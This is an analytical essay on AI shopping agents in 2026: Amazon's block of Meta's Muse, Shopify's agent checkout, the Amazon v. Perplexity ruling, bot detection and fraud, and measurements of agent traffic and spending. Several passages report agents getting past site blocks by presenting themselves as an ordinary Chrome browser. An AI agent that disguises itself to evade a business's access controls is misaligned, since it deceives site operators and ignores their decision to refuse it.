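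The cost of running an agent is also an obstacle. Acharya estimated that a very ambitious personal agent costs about $20 per user per day, or more than $7,000 a year. The agent would have to obtain many air-fare refunds to cover that. Of the 122 assistants that Pawlan tracks, 65 charge users, from the start or once they reach a limit, and only 13 are entirely free. Costs may fall steeply, and Meta already offers Muse free for most uses, but Meta then has to recover the money some other way.

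Moore and Moore concede that consumer adoption of AI has stayed "so limited outside ChatGPT". They mainly blame the lack of a new sales channel, but Thompson's remark suggests the simpler explanation that most people don't have much shopping they want done faster. If Moore and Moore are right, agent purchases should spread across most kinds of goods as more shops give agents access. But if Thompson is right, people may well use agents for refunds, forms and phone bills while still choosing goods such as lamps themselves.

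## Why Amazon shuts agents out and Shopify lets them in

On the evening of 20 September 2026, Amazon began stopping Meta's Muse agent from shopping on its site, twelve days after Muse launched. The next day, Shopify announced its checkout deal with Meta. Immerman and Rodriguez think both choices can make sense because the two companies earn their money differently.

### Amazon's stated reasons

Amazon asked Meta to take its site out of Muse, and Meta refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). Customers who sent Muse to Amazon then got an error message stating that continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violated Amazon's terms of use, 钛媒体's *Muse火了，然后呢？* reported. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

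Amazon's most concrete complaint is about transparency. Every browser sends a short label with each request to a website, and Amazon said Muse's requests didn't identify it as an agent. According to 钛媒体's *Muse能带火国内个人AI智能体吗？*, Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson told Bloomberg that apps that buy from other businesses for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. Amazon made the same argument in November 2025 about Comet, a browser with a shopping assistant made by the AI search company Perplexity. It also complained that Comet gave customers a worse shopping and service experience.

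Amazon said Muse appeared to collect and store customers' login details. Meta replied that Muse can't access passwords or payment information. Both statements could be true, because Meta's computers store the password but the AI model never sees it. To let Muse in, Amazon would have to trust Meta, a rival in advertising, to protect its customers' logins.

The day after the block, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app. Malware already on the computer could steal the user's authentication data and use it to give Muse commands in her name. Meta soon released a fix. Amazon hadn't cited this flaw, but it illustrates the risk that a thief who controls an agent can use any shop the agent is logged in to.

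Security doesn't fully explain the policy, because Amazon also blocks programs that only read its pages and never touch a customer's account. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported in November that Amazon had blocked more of OpenAI's crawlers, including ones that gather pages for training and search. A few weeks earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that in Amazon's position he would fight back. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents as well. Meanwhile, 字母榜's *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026) points out that Amazon's own agent visits other companies' sites.

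### What an unseen advertisement is worth

Amazon took in $69 billion from advertising in 2025. Its operating income outside AWS, its cloud computing business, was $34 billion. Immerman and Rodriguez assume that Amazon keeps 70% of advertising revenue after direct costs, which comes to about $48 billion. By that estimate, everything else outside AWS lost about $14 billion. The 70% is a guess, but even at 50%, advertising would account for all $34 billion.

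So if a shopper never looks at an advertisement, her order may be worth very little to Amazon. The averages exaggerate this somewhat, because the warehouses already exist, so one more parcel costs less than the average one. But they show why Amazon might not want an agent to bring it an order it would have received anyway.

Most of this money comes from sponsored listings. A headphone maker pays, usually per click, to appear above the ordinary search results. A person who clicks is interested and may buy, and someone who scrolls past may still remember the brand. If an agent does the searching, the user never sees the results page. The agent may open a sponsored listing only to read the price, so the click wouldn't show that anyone wants headphones, and sellers would bid less for each one. Amazon could also lose sales to Walmart or Target if the many people who begin their product searches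 on Amazon began with an agent instead, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*.

United Airlines also blocks shopping agents at checkout, according to *No Shirt, No Shoes, No Service for Bots* (Tunguz, 2026). An agent told to buy the cheapest aisle seat won't add insurance on impulse, so airlines, too, stand to lose sales of extras. Tunguz put advertising and add-ons such as seat upgrades, trip insurance and extended warranties at 12% to 20% of revenue for companies like these, and at 100% to 127% of operating profit.

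A marketplace can also lose the whole order if an agent buys directly from the seller. One stock analyst, who owns Meta shares, asked Meta's Muse to recommend somewhere to stay, based partly on his past Airbnb bookings. Muse chose a place, found that booking directly with the host cost about 60% less, and asked whether to do so. Savings that large must be unusual, but even a small saving would give an agent a reason to bypass the marketplace.

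### Why Shopify gains from almost any sale

Shopify charges merchants for its software and earns more when they process payments through it. Immerman and Rodriguez point out that Shopify has no advertising business comparable to Amazon's to protect. Shopify earns its payment fee whether Muse or a person buys headphones from one of its merchants.

Shopify collects its merchants' products in a catalogue that agents can search directly. It handles purchases through the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared set of rules for orders placed by agents. Under these rules, Muse can search a merchant's shop, fill a cart and pay. A source told Weber and colleagues that the deal with Meta probably won't be exclusive, because Shopify wants to work with every agent maker.

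Shopify set conditions too. Mobile Dev Memo's *Agentic commerce is a mirage*, citing The Information, describes an earlier version of Shopify's agent service that required a person to review each order. Agents also had to pay through Shop Pay, Shopify's checkout service. Agents threaten Shopify much less than Amazon because Shopify mainly needs to control how shoppers pay, while Amazon wants to control what they see.

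Shopify's merchants may gain less from agents than Shopify does. If Muse finds the same headphones $10 cheaper in another Shopify shop, Shopify earns nearly the same fee, but the first merchant loses the sale. A merchant that relies on add-ons also has United's problem. Shopify's enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence that agents are good for its merchants.

Advertising doesn't fully explain who blocks agents, either. Immerman and Rodriguez calculate that advertising brings in more than the entire operating profit at both Amazon and the grocery delivery company Instacart, yet Instacart is integrating with Muse. They explain the difference by how many new customers an agent could bring. Many people already start their shopping on Amazon, but most grocery shoppers don't start on Instacart, so Instacart has more orders to gain. A popular restaurant has almost no customers to gain because it fills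 its tables anyway. Weber and colleagues report that agents are swarming restaurant reservation systems, and they expect that some restaurants or booking platforms may ban the agents.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before it blocked Muse, Amazon tried to keep Perplexity's Comet out through the courts. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity released Comet anyway, and declined to give Comet's assistant a label that Amazon could recognize and block, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It accused Perplexity of disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser to get into customers' accounts.

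In March 2026, the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction that barred the assistant from the password-protected parts of the store while the case continued. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports that the injunction was on hold by 2 April, after an order from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

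The appeal turned on how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the process:

1. The browser on the user's own computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions, such as which button to click.
4. The browser carries them out on the user's computer.

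Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Perplexity compared its Comet assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout, and argued that the assistant did nothing a person with a browser couldn't do. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. At the hearing in June, one judge worried that applying a decades-old computer fraud law to AI would have unintended consequences.

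On 4 August, a panel of three judges threw out the injunction. The federal law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They considered the assistant a tool, however advanced, so the user is the one who accesses Amazon. The California claim failed for the same reason. Amazon had relied on an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit held a company, Power Ventures, liable for its use of Facebook. The panel found that the judges in that case had assumed, without examining the point, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers.

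This was the first federal appeals court ruling on how hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges kept the decision narrow and wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They noted that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The panel had decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, so it sent the lawsuit back to the district court. On 20 September, Amazon blocked Muse, which it could do without a court order.

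### If a customer lends an agent her login

The August ruling treats shopping through Comet as the user's own activity. This protects Perplexity, but Amazon can still hold the user to the terms she agreed to. She isn't hacking, because she has an account and Amazon's permission to use it. If she breaks the terms, the penalty would probably be a warning or a suspended account.

Agent makers can face contract claims too. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat hiQ's collection of public LinkedIn profiles as hacking, but a lower court later found that the company had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray notes that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

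If Amazon eventually wins, an agent maker will need the shop's permission as well as the customer's. Most agent makers would probably drop any shop that refused. The judges also feared that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminals for using an AI browser. Prosecution for buying headphones this way seems unlikely, but it would be possible under that reading.

The ruling may not cover Muse. Comet contacts Amazon from the user's own computer, whereas Muse, like Grok Bot, Instinct and Dots, runs on a computer in the cloud. Ropes & Gray warns that a court could decide differently if an agent maker's machines contact the shop directly. Meta could argue that the customer still gives the instructions, but the panel relied heavily on Perplexity's servers not contacting Amazon's. A customer who gives Muse her login therefore has less legal certainty than one who uses Comet, even though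 she may see little difference between them.

### How shops spot agents, and why they worry about fraud

The simplest way for a site to turn programs away is to list them in a public file called robots.txt. Well-behaved crawlers obey this file, but nothing forces a program to read it. Mobile Dev Memo found that Amazon's file excluded Google's Project Mariner agent and crawlers for Perplexity and Claude, among others. A site can also block requests labeled as coming from an unwelcome agent, but this fails if the agent uses the same label as Chrome.

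Shops therefore look for other signs. A visitor that fills in a form in half a second is probably software, and so is one that connects from a data center instead of a home. Muse should be easier to catch by its connection than Comet, which uses the customer's own. When a shop suspects software, it can show a CAPTCHA, refuse the login or block the checkout. Rules that are too strict also turn away people who type fast or use unusual software.

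Shops built these defenses largely against thieves. Criminals use bots to test stolen card numbers at checkouts, and Bain's *Agentic AI Commerce* says bots have been the quickest way for fraud rings to drain large numbers of stolen cards. By the time the chargeback arrives, the shop has usually shipped the goods, so it loses the goods and the money.

A legitimate agent can look much like one of these bots. It works quickly from an unfamiliar computer, and Muse's single-use card numbers give the shop less history to judge the customer by. Shops can also face chargebacks when no theft has occurred, because a customer may dispute a purchase her agent made if she doesn't recognize it. On 22 September, six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, warned that shopping and paying through agents could lead to fraud and leaks of private data.

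Agents could make this easier by proving who they are. Cloudflare's *Get started with Agentic Commerce* promotes Web Bot Auth, in which an agent's maker publishes a digital key and signs each of the agent's requests with a matching secret key. The shop checks the signature against the published key. Another bot can copy Muse's name, but it can't produce Meta's signature without the secret key, so the shop can admit Muse and still block unknown bots. Cloudflare sells bot detection and has an interest in shops sorting their traffic this way.

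Payment tokens protect the payment itself, which a signature can't do. A token replaces the card number, and only the intended recipient can redeem it. Bain says it often carries extra proof that the account holder authorized the payment. Tokens should reduce fraud with stolen cards, but they can't prove that the agent picked what the customer wanted.

Identification also makes an agent easier to block, so an agent maker that expects a refusal has little reason to sign its requests. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves, but it also asked Meta to remove the store from Muse altogether, and it didn't promise to admit Muse if Meta added a label. Identification schemes should work best for shops that want agents but fear fraud, which describes many Shopify merchants better than it describes Amazon.

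### Will the blockers give way?

The a16z researchers tested how far agents could get on Amazon. EconoTimes reports that Grok Bot reached the cart in every run, while Amazon blocked Muse, Instinct and Dots in every attempt. These consistent results suggest that Amazon had recognized three of the agents but not yet the fourth, since agents that were just bad at using the site would probably have succeeded occasionally. However, reaching the cart isn't the same as completing a purchase.

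Grok Bot may not have kept that advantage for long. On 15 October, a user posted a screenshot of Amazon's warning and said his Grok Bot could no longer open the site. The article's test included OpenAI's Dots, which came out at the end of September, so it can't have happened much earlier than that. The researchers may have tested Grok Bot in the two weeks or so before Amazon blocked it, or Amazon may have blocked some users' bots and missed others. Either way, the article doesn't show that Grok Bot can shop on Amazon now.

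Moore and Moore expect blockers to give way, and Weber and colleagues also find it hard to imagine the ban lasting if customers want to use agents. Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the ban the only opening he had seen for Amazon's competitors to grow fast, according to 财联社's *亚马逊封禁AI代理Grok Bot 马斯克快速回应：应做个竞品购物网站* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok Bot, told users to shop elsewhere and suggested that perhaps someone should start a rival to Amazon.

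Immerman and Rodriguez cite Domino's as a precedent. It stayed off DoorDash and Uber Eats for years because it already delivered its own pizzas and didn't want to pay another company for access to its customers. It eventually joined because the apps could bring in people who wouldn't have ordered from Domino's directly, but it reserved its loyalty program for orders placed through its own site and app.

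Amazon is in a stronger position than Domino's was. An agent that can't buy from Amazon is less useful to the many people who already want to shop there, so the ban hurts Meta as well as Amazon. Immerman and Rodriguez expect Amazon to keep some of what it earns now if it ever lets Muse back in. It might charge agent makers a fee or make them send the customer to Amazon's own assistant for the final choice.

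The prediction fits China less well. ByteDance's Doubao assistant can operate other companies' apps on a phone, but on 14 October ByteDance published a list of 151 apps that refuse it, including the shopping apps Taobao and Pinduoduo, the payment app Alipay and the messaging app WeChat. When the largest platforms all block the assistant, customers who want to use it have few alternatives, so no single platform loses much by blocking it. In the United States, shoppers can turn to Walmart, Instacart and Shopify merchants, so Amazon is under more pressure to let agents in.

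Moore and Moore are probably right about shops that earn most of their money from selling goods and still have many customers to win. Amazon has more reason to wait, because letting agents in would sacrifice advertising income on orders it already receives to keep orders it may not yet be losing. It seems more likely to make agreements with some agent makers, on terms that protect its advertising, than to let all agents in. It will have little reason to hurry even those agreements until customers who use agents start taking a noticeable share of their spending elsewhere.

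## How much agents buy

Amazon would worry most about the share of shoppers' money that agents spend, which Moore and Moore don't give. Their growth figures measure several different things, only some of which concern agents.

The figures cover agent traffic, AI referrals, orders and payments. A shop may credit an order to AI even when a person followed a link, chose the product and paid. An agent has completed a purchase only if it places the order and makes the payment, whether or not the user taps to approve it.

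### Shopify's first quarter

Moore and Moore begin with Shopify, whose stores received eight times as much AI-driven traffic in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and nearly thirteen times as many orders from AI-powered searches. Both figures come from Shopify's own earnings results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drove Orders on Shopify Up 13 Times in Q1*.

The traffic figure counts referrals, which are visits that began on AI platforms such as ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, according to Shopifreaks' *Shopify data shows AI-referred shoppers convert nearly 50% higher* (2026). People must have placed nearly all the orders themselves, because few shops offered any other way to buy. By March, only "about a dozen" of Shopify's millions of merchants were using agentic commerce technology such as Instant Checkout, according to Marketing Brew's *Shopify is pushing forward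 with agents and AI*. EconoTimes' headline, *AI agents drive eightfold rise in traffic to Shopify stores* (2026), wrongly attributes the traffic to agents. The same article notes that a16z hadn't independently verified the figures it took from others.

Shopify didn't give the numbers of visits or orders behind the multiples. Unpaid results in Google and similar search engines still sent its merchants more visits than all the AI platforms combined.

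The missing base matters because eightfold growth can still mean few visits. Suppose a shop gets 100,000 visits a month, including 100 (0.1%) from AI assistants and 40,000 from organic search. Eightfold growth raises the AI visits to 800, or 0.8% if the total hardly changes. If organic search grows by 5%, roughly the rate that Blackbelt Commerce gives for Shopify stores over this period, it adds 2,000 visits, nearly three times the 700 that AI added.

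An eightfold rise in AI referrals and a thirteenfold rise in orders show how much the conversion rate grew, but not what the rate is. For example, two shops could each go from 1,000 AI referrals last year to 8,000 now. If one went from 10 orders to 130, its rate rose from 1% to 1.6%. If the other went from 30 orders to 390, its rate rose from 3% to 4.9%.

The division shows at most that orders per visit rose by about 60%, and only if both counts cover the same shoppers. EconoTimes' *Shopify AI Search Orders Reach Nearly 13 Times Year-Earlier Level* (2026) points out that traffic referred by AI and orders attributed to AI searches are separate measures. For example, an order placed inside ChatGPT could add to the order count without adding a visit.

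Risley (2026), writing for Shopify, reported that AI-referred shoppers convert at a rate nearly 50% higher than visitors from organic search, and that their average order is 14% larger. Together, those differences make an AI referral worth about 70% more in sales than a visit from search. This may be partly because more than half of AI referrals land directly on a product page, compared with about 20% of visits from search, which fits the idea that these shoppers were already close to buying.

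A second large dataset, Adobe's measurements of traffic to US retail sites, supports Moore and Moore's claim that AI referrals convert well. In March 2026, visitors from AI converted 42% better than other visitors, according to PYMNTS's *Retail's Best Customer Now Arrives From ChatGPT*. A year earlier, they had converted 38% worse.

Shopify's vice president of product, Mani Fazeli, doesn't treat such referrals as agent purchases. On Retailgentic's podcast *Shopify's Agentic Commerce Playbook*, he divided agentic commerce into four stages: crawl, walk, run and fly. The first is AI-driven discovery, which he considers the most important stage today, and the last is an agent spending a budget at its own discretion. He placed the industry "somewhere between walk and run".

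### Muse's arrival in the traffic figures

Moore and Moore's other main growth figure does concern agents, and comes from HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots and counts the requests that agents send to its customers' websites. Each request asks for one page or piece of data, so one shopping trip can produce dozens. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that October's total was 2.6 times September's and roughly eight times August's. Muse sent 59% of October's requests, which Moore and Moore round to 60%, and three OpenAI products sent about 30%.

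Muse launched on 8 September, so the August total contained none of its traffic. For every 100 requests agents sent in August, they sent about 800 in October, of which 472 came from Muse and 328 from all other agents. Without Muse, traffic still grew a little more than threefold. Meta said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day. Most of the eightfold rise came from Muse's launch, so it is a poor basis for expecting the same growth every two months.

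In October, 85% of these requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached checkout. Checkout requests roughly doubled that month, but total requests grew faster, so checkout's share fell. HUMAN Security classifies requests by the page they reach, not by what the user wanted, and some visits to product and search pages may have led to purchases that people finished themselves.

Microsoft's website analytics tool, Clarity, recorded checkout in 25% of agent sessions and 15% of human ones (Rijo, 2026, *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans*). This is compatible with the previous finding because a session is a whole visit, which can include many requests. If an agent makes four visits of 13 requests each and opens the checkout once, checkout appears in 25% of its sessions but 1.9% of its requests. Clarity's figure suggests that agents often arrive with a definite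 task, but it doesn't establish how many orders they placed, or whether the agent or its user pressed the button when both were using the same browser.

Other security companies report very different growth. DataDome found that AI agent traffic rose 41.5% in the third quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*), while Cheq recorded a hundredfold surge (Angelo, 2026, *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*). DataDome's number is lower partly because its quarter ended before October and it detected Muse only in the last nine days of the quarter. Each company also sees a different set of websites.

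Agents' share of all website visitors is more informative. In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, Packer (2026) used a bot detection service he runs to examine 9.8 million visitors over the 30 days to 28 November. AI agents browsing for a person made up 0.2% of them, or about 20,000 visitors. Leaving out other bots raises the share to 0.35%. Packer's service has only a few dozen customers, and it misses chatbots that fetch a page's text without opening a real browser. Still, agents were a tiny part of the traffic even after the eightfold growth that HUMAN reported.

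### Bots and agents

This is hard to reconcile with the first article's opening, where Moore and Moore write that agents "now make up the majority of web traffic". They name no source in the text. The closest match is a figure from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web. In June 2026, its public tracker attributed 57.6% of web requests to bots and 42.4% to humans, according to IBM's *The web’s top user?*.

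Cloudflare counted all automated traffic, including crawlers that build search indexes, programs that copy prices from shops, and bots that test stolen cards. Most of these are not acting for a shopper and will never buy anything. The bot share also depends on which requests are counted. Packer notes that bots send over 60% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network but 39% of requests for JSON, a data format that modern pages load in the background. Fortune (2026) cites another estimate of 53% and quotes PitchBook analyst Rudy Yang, who says that no single company can see activity across the whole web.

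An executive at HUMAN, which counts agents separately from other automated traffic, said in MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* that about half of the traffic the company sees is automated and about 2% is agentic. By that count, only about one automated request in 25 comes from an agent. Moore and Moore's claim is therefore wrong about agents, though it would be reasonable if it said "bots".

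HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) illustrates the small-base problem. It found that traffic from agents and agentic browsers grew 7,851% in a year, to about 80 times its earlier level. Even so, agents accounted for only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. Almost all the rest came from crawlers that collect training data and scrapers that gather pages for immediate use.

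### Eleven percent of shopping journeys

Moore and Moore also cite an estimate that in 11% of US shopping journeys, the shopper visited an AI service before visiting a site where they could buy. They again name no source, and they describe the figure as the position "pre-agents". It measures an even looser connection than a referral. A shopper who asks ChatGPT about vacuum cleaners on Monday and types in Target's address on Thursday could count toward the 11%, even if ChatGPT never mentioned Target. The journey also need not end in a purchase.

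The estimate looks low compared with the holiday figures. One in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI (The Agile Brand Guide, *The First Agentic Holiday Season*, 2026), and more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose (Manic, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, 2026). AI use has certainly grown, but some of the gap exists because the holiday figures count shoppers, while the estimate counts journeys. Someone who shops for ten presents and asks an AI about one of them counts as a shopper who used AI, even though she used it in only a tenth of her journeys.

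### Where agents spend

The YipitData figures in the second article come closer to measuring how much agents buy. They cover purchases that Muse and other consumer agents helped make. Moore and Moore list the top 50 merchants by spending and by number of transactions. Expedia and Booking.com received the most money, and travel was the largest category.

This fits Pawlan's remark that people don't travel often. Travel can lead in spending without leading in number of purchases, since one $1,500 family holiday adds as much to total spending as thirty $50 orders.

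Nearly a third of the spending at the 50 merchants went to marketplaces and aggregators, which collect offers from many suppliers, EconoTimes reported. Adding retailers that also host outside sellers, such as Walmart, raises the share to 46%, and adding conventional shops that stock several brands raises it to 55%. So agents don't yet seem to be bypassing intermediaries on a large scale, although much of this result comes from the travel sites. Ranking only the 50 largest merchants also favours big platforms, because it leaves out small shops, even if a thousand of them each receive a few agent orders.

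Moore and Moore's text doesn't give the period, the total amount spent or the number of shoppers in YipitData's sample. Without the total, readers can't tell whether Expedia came first with $50 million or with $500,000. If the sample was small, a few expensive holidays could have decided the order. The period matters because Amazon blocked Muse. If most of the data comes from after the block, Amazon's place in the ranking reflects what agents could reach at least as much as where users wanted to shop.

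By Instinct's own figure, its annualised transaction volume had passed $1 billion by late September, about half of it from travel, according to Huxiu's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026). Instinct places orders for its users with their bank cards, so this is close to a measure of agent-completed payments. The amount is large for a service that was still invitation-only.

But "annualised" means that Instinct projected a short period's spending over a year. One billion dollars a year is about $2.7 million a day. Instinct's user numbers were growing by 10% to 11% a day at the time, which doubles them in about a week. If spending had always grown at that pace, all of Instinct's orders up to then would have totalled only about $30 million. The real total was probably higher, since growth is unlikely to have been that fast from the start, but it may have been far below $1 billion.

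The US Census Bureau estimated online retail sales at about $1.19 trillion for 2024. That excludes online travel agencies, so only the non-travel half of Instinct's volume is comparable. Even Instinct's full annualised volume of $500 million is about 0.04% of the Census total. Other agents would add to this share, including Muse, which has many more users than Instinct.

### Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday

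The weekend from Thanksgiving, on 26 November, to Cyber Monday was the first big shopping season for Muse, Instinct, Grok Bot and Dots. Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, reported in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) that agents placed 197 times as many orders on its network as in the 2025 peak season. This is the strictest measure of the season, because Forter counts an order only if the agent handled everything from finding the product to paying for it. Muse placed 53% of the agent orders, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). About 20% went through a commerce protocol, so Moore and Moore seem to be right that most agents still use the browser.

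None of those four agents existed publicly in the 2025 season, so Forter was comparing against almost nothing. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days in 2025. Agents therefore accounted for about 0.05% of the money, or slightly less if Stripe's total grew this year.

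In Manic's data, agents placed about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders, or 0.016%. That is lower than Stripe's figure for their share of spending, but agents seem to place bigger orders. Forter's average order was $218 for agents and $98 for direct purchases. Applying that ratio to Manic's figure gives about 0.036% of spending, which is close to Stripe's result given that the data come from different sources. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) put agents at under 1% of transactions, which is true but makes their share sound far larger than it was.

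Stripe doesn't process every agent purchase, and its count might miss a hotel booked on Expedia with the user's own card. But agents' share of spending would be small even if Stripe missed most of their purchases. Salesforce expected shoppers to spend $357 billion around Black Friday, according to *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (Hale, 2026). If agents had spent fifty times what Stripe recorded, they would still have accounted for less than 0.3% of that.

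Referrals and agent browsing were larger, as in the rest of the year. Salesforce found that AI traffic in the United States was up 67% on the previous year. In its earlier data on 1.5 billion shoppers worldwide, AI chat referrals grew between 150% and 428% in every quarter. Growth may be slowing as the base gets larger, although the two figures cover different places. Commercetools, which makes software for online shops, saw traffic from AI shopping agents quadruple in a month, mostly because of personal agents (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*). Shopify's AI sales on Black Friday were 3.3 times last year's, but the company gave no dollar amount for them (Ehsan, 2026, *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*). Its merchants sold $7.6 billion in all that day.

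During the holidays, brands with AI shopping agents grew their sales 69% faster than traditional retailers, according to The Agile Brand Guide. The brands run these agents themselves, as Walmart does with Sparky, so the figure has little to do with Muse. Brands that invest early in such tools may also have been growing faster already.

Brian Stempeck, whose start-up Evertune tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth in agent purchases "definitely disappointing". Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, was more positive, describing agent shopping as a three-month-old technology whose users seem to be coming back. Repeat use would be a better sign for Moore and Moore than any of the multiples, since a launch on Muse's scale attracts many people who only want to try the product once.

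How much the small share matters depends on how long the growth lasts. Agents' purchases would have to grow a hundredfold to reach 5% of the money that passes through Stripe. That would take nearly four years at the pace of Shopify's AI sales, which is 3.3-fold a year. It would take about five months at the pace of Forter's agent orders, which grew sixteenfold between the first week of September and Cyber Week. But those weeks included Muse's launch and the start of the Christmas rush, so the slower estimate seems more realistic.

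## What makes an agent choose one product over another

Spending data shows which shops agents buy from, but not why an agent picked one pair of headphones over another. To find out, Moore and Moore, with The Prompting Company, gave 1,270 prompts to Grok Bot, Muse, Instinct and Dots and collected 11,307 completed runs. Some prompts were about physical products and others were about software. For comparison, they also gave shopping requests to the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity.

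That is about nine runs per prompt, or just over two per agent if the runs were spread evenly. Repeating a prompt is useful because an AI model can answer it differently each time.

A seller can lose a sale because the agent never finds the product, or because it finds the product and chooses another.

### Getting onto the shortlist

Chatbots and agents search differently, according to Moore and Moore. A chatbot starts from its training data and searches the web if it needs more options or has to check a fact. It relies on review sites, the press and forums, sometimes more than on product pages. It produces a few good suggestions, which may not be in stock.

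An agent first checks what it has stored about the user, then its connectors and catalogues, and then does outside research, mostly through web search. This order could matter a lot to sellers. A good magazine review may be enough to get a pair of headphones into a chatbot's answer, but an agent that finds a suitable pair in a catalogue may never see the review.

The best evidence on how agents choose products comes from Muse, the only one of the four agents that fully exposes its research logs. Muse takes at most 50 options from Meta's catalogue, which Meta has commercial reasons to put first. Sometimes the search ends there. When Muse also opens a browser, it looks at three product pages on average. A low price and excellent reviews can therefore help a headphone maker outside Meta's catalogue only if Muse searches the web and the maker's page is one of the three or so it opens.

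Moore and Moore infer that the other agents search about as narrowly as Muse, because their recommendations overlap so much. But agents that each compared 500 pairs of headphones would also agree often if they all ranked them by price and reviews. So the overlap doesn't prove that the other agents search narrowly, and the only direct evidence of a narrow search comes from Muse's logs.

### How often the agents agree

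For broad requests, when one agent picked a product, at least one other agent picked it too 73% of the time. In nearly a quarter of cases, all four agents had the same top pick.

These two numbers say more together than separately. Suppose each agent picks one product per request, and each of the other three has the same chance, p, of matching it, independently of the others. The chance that none of them matches is (1 − p)³. Since 73% of picks had a match, this must equal 27%:

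(1 − p)³ = 0.27, so 1 − p ≈ 0.65 and p ≈ 0.35

Any two agents would therefore agree on about 35% of requests. All four would agree only when the other three match the first, which has a probability of p³, or about 4%.

The reported figure is more than five times that, so the chance of a match must vary between requests. A mixture of two kinds of request fits much better. If all four agents share a default pick for 22% of requests, and any two match 30% of the time on the rest, the overlap is 73% and four-way agreement is 24%. Other mixtures would also fit, but they would all need some requests on which agents nearly always agree and many on which they often disagree.

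Even the more open requests lead agents to a narrow set of products. Agreement of 30% is high for a product like headphones, which has hundreds of models on sale. Two agents choosing at random from the same three or four products would match between 25% and 33% of the time.

The calculation assumes that "picked" and "top pick" mean the same thing. If an agent "picked" every product it suggested, the 73% would be easier to reach. Any two agents would then agree on their first choice less than 35% of the time, and without strong defaults it would be even harder to explain why the top pick was the same in a quarter of cases. Questions with only two possible answers would also inflate the overlap. If four agents each flipped a coin to choose between two hairdryers, each pick would have an 87.5% chance of matching at least one other. Moore and Moore present the figure as a result for broad requests,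 so they probably left such questions out.

Latent Space, an AI newsletter, found a similar pattern in a separate survey that asked frontier models to recommend products in 161 categories. In 28 of them, or 17%, the same product was the dominant first choice for every model. Because the survey tested models rather than personal agents with shopping catalogues, the result suggests that some defaults come from what the models have learned and not just from the few pages an agent opens.

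The defaults also depend on who made the model. When Latent Space asked models to recommend a coding agent, Anthropic's tended to favor Claude Code and OpenAI's tended to favor Codex, although some GPT models recommended Claude.

### How the request changes the pick

In one of Moore and Moore's examples, agents chose between two hair stylers, the Shark FlexStyle and the more expensive Dyson Airwrap. Given no further details, agents chose the Shark in 91% of runs, citing reviews that described similar performance at a lower price. When the user mentioned fine or color-treated hair, agents chose the Dyson in 51% of runs. When she said she needed the product for daily use, they chose the Dyson in 88%.

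The 51% is effectively a tie, but still a large increase from at most 9%. Moore and Moore attribute the changes to features such as weight, maximum temperature and noise, which made Dyson's higher price easier to justify. A stronger test would have removed one of those details from Dyson's page to see whether the agents went back to Shark.

The daily-use result is a little worrying for shoppers, because many people who buy a hair styler plan to use it every day but may not think to tell an agent.

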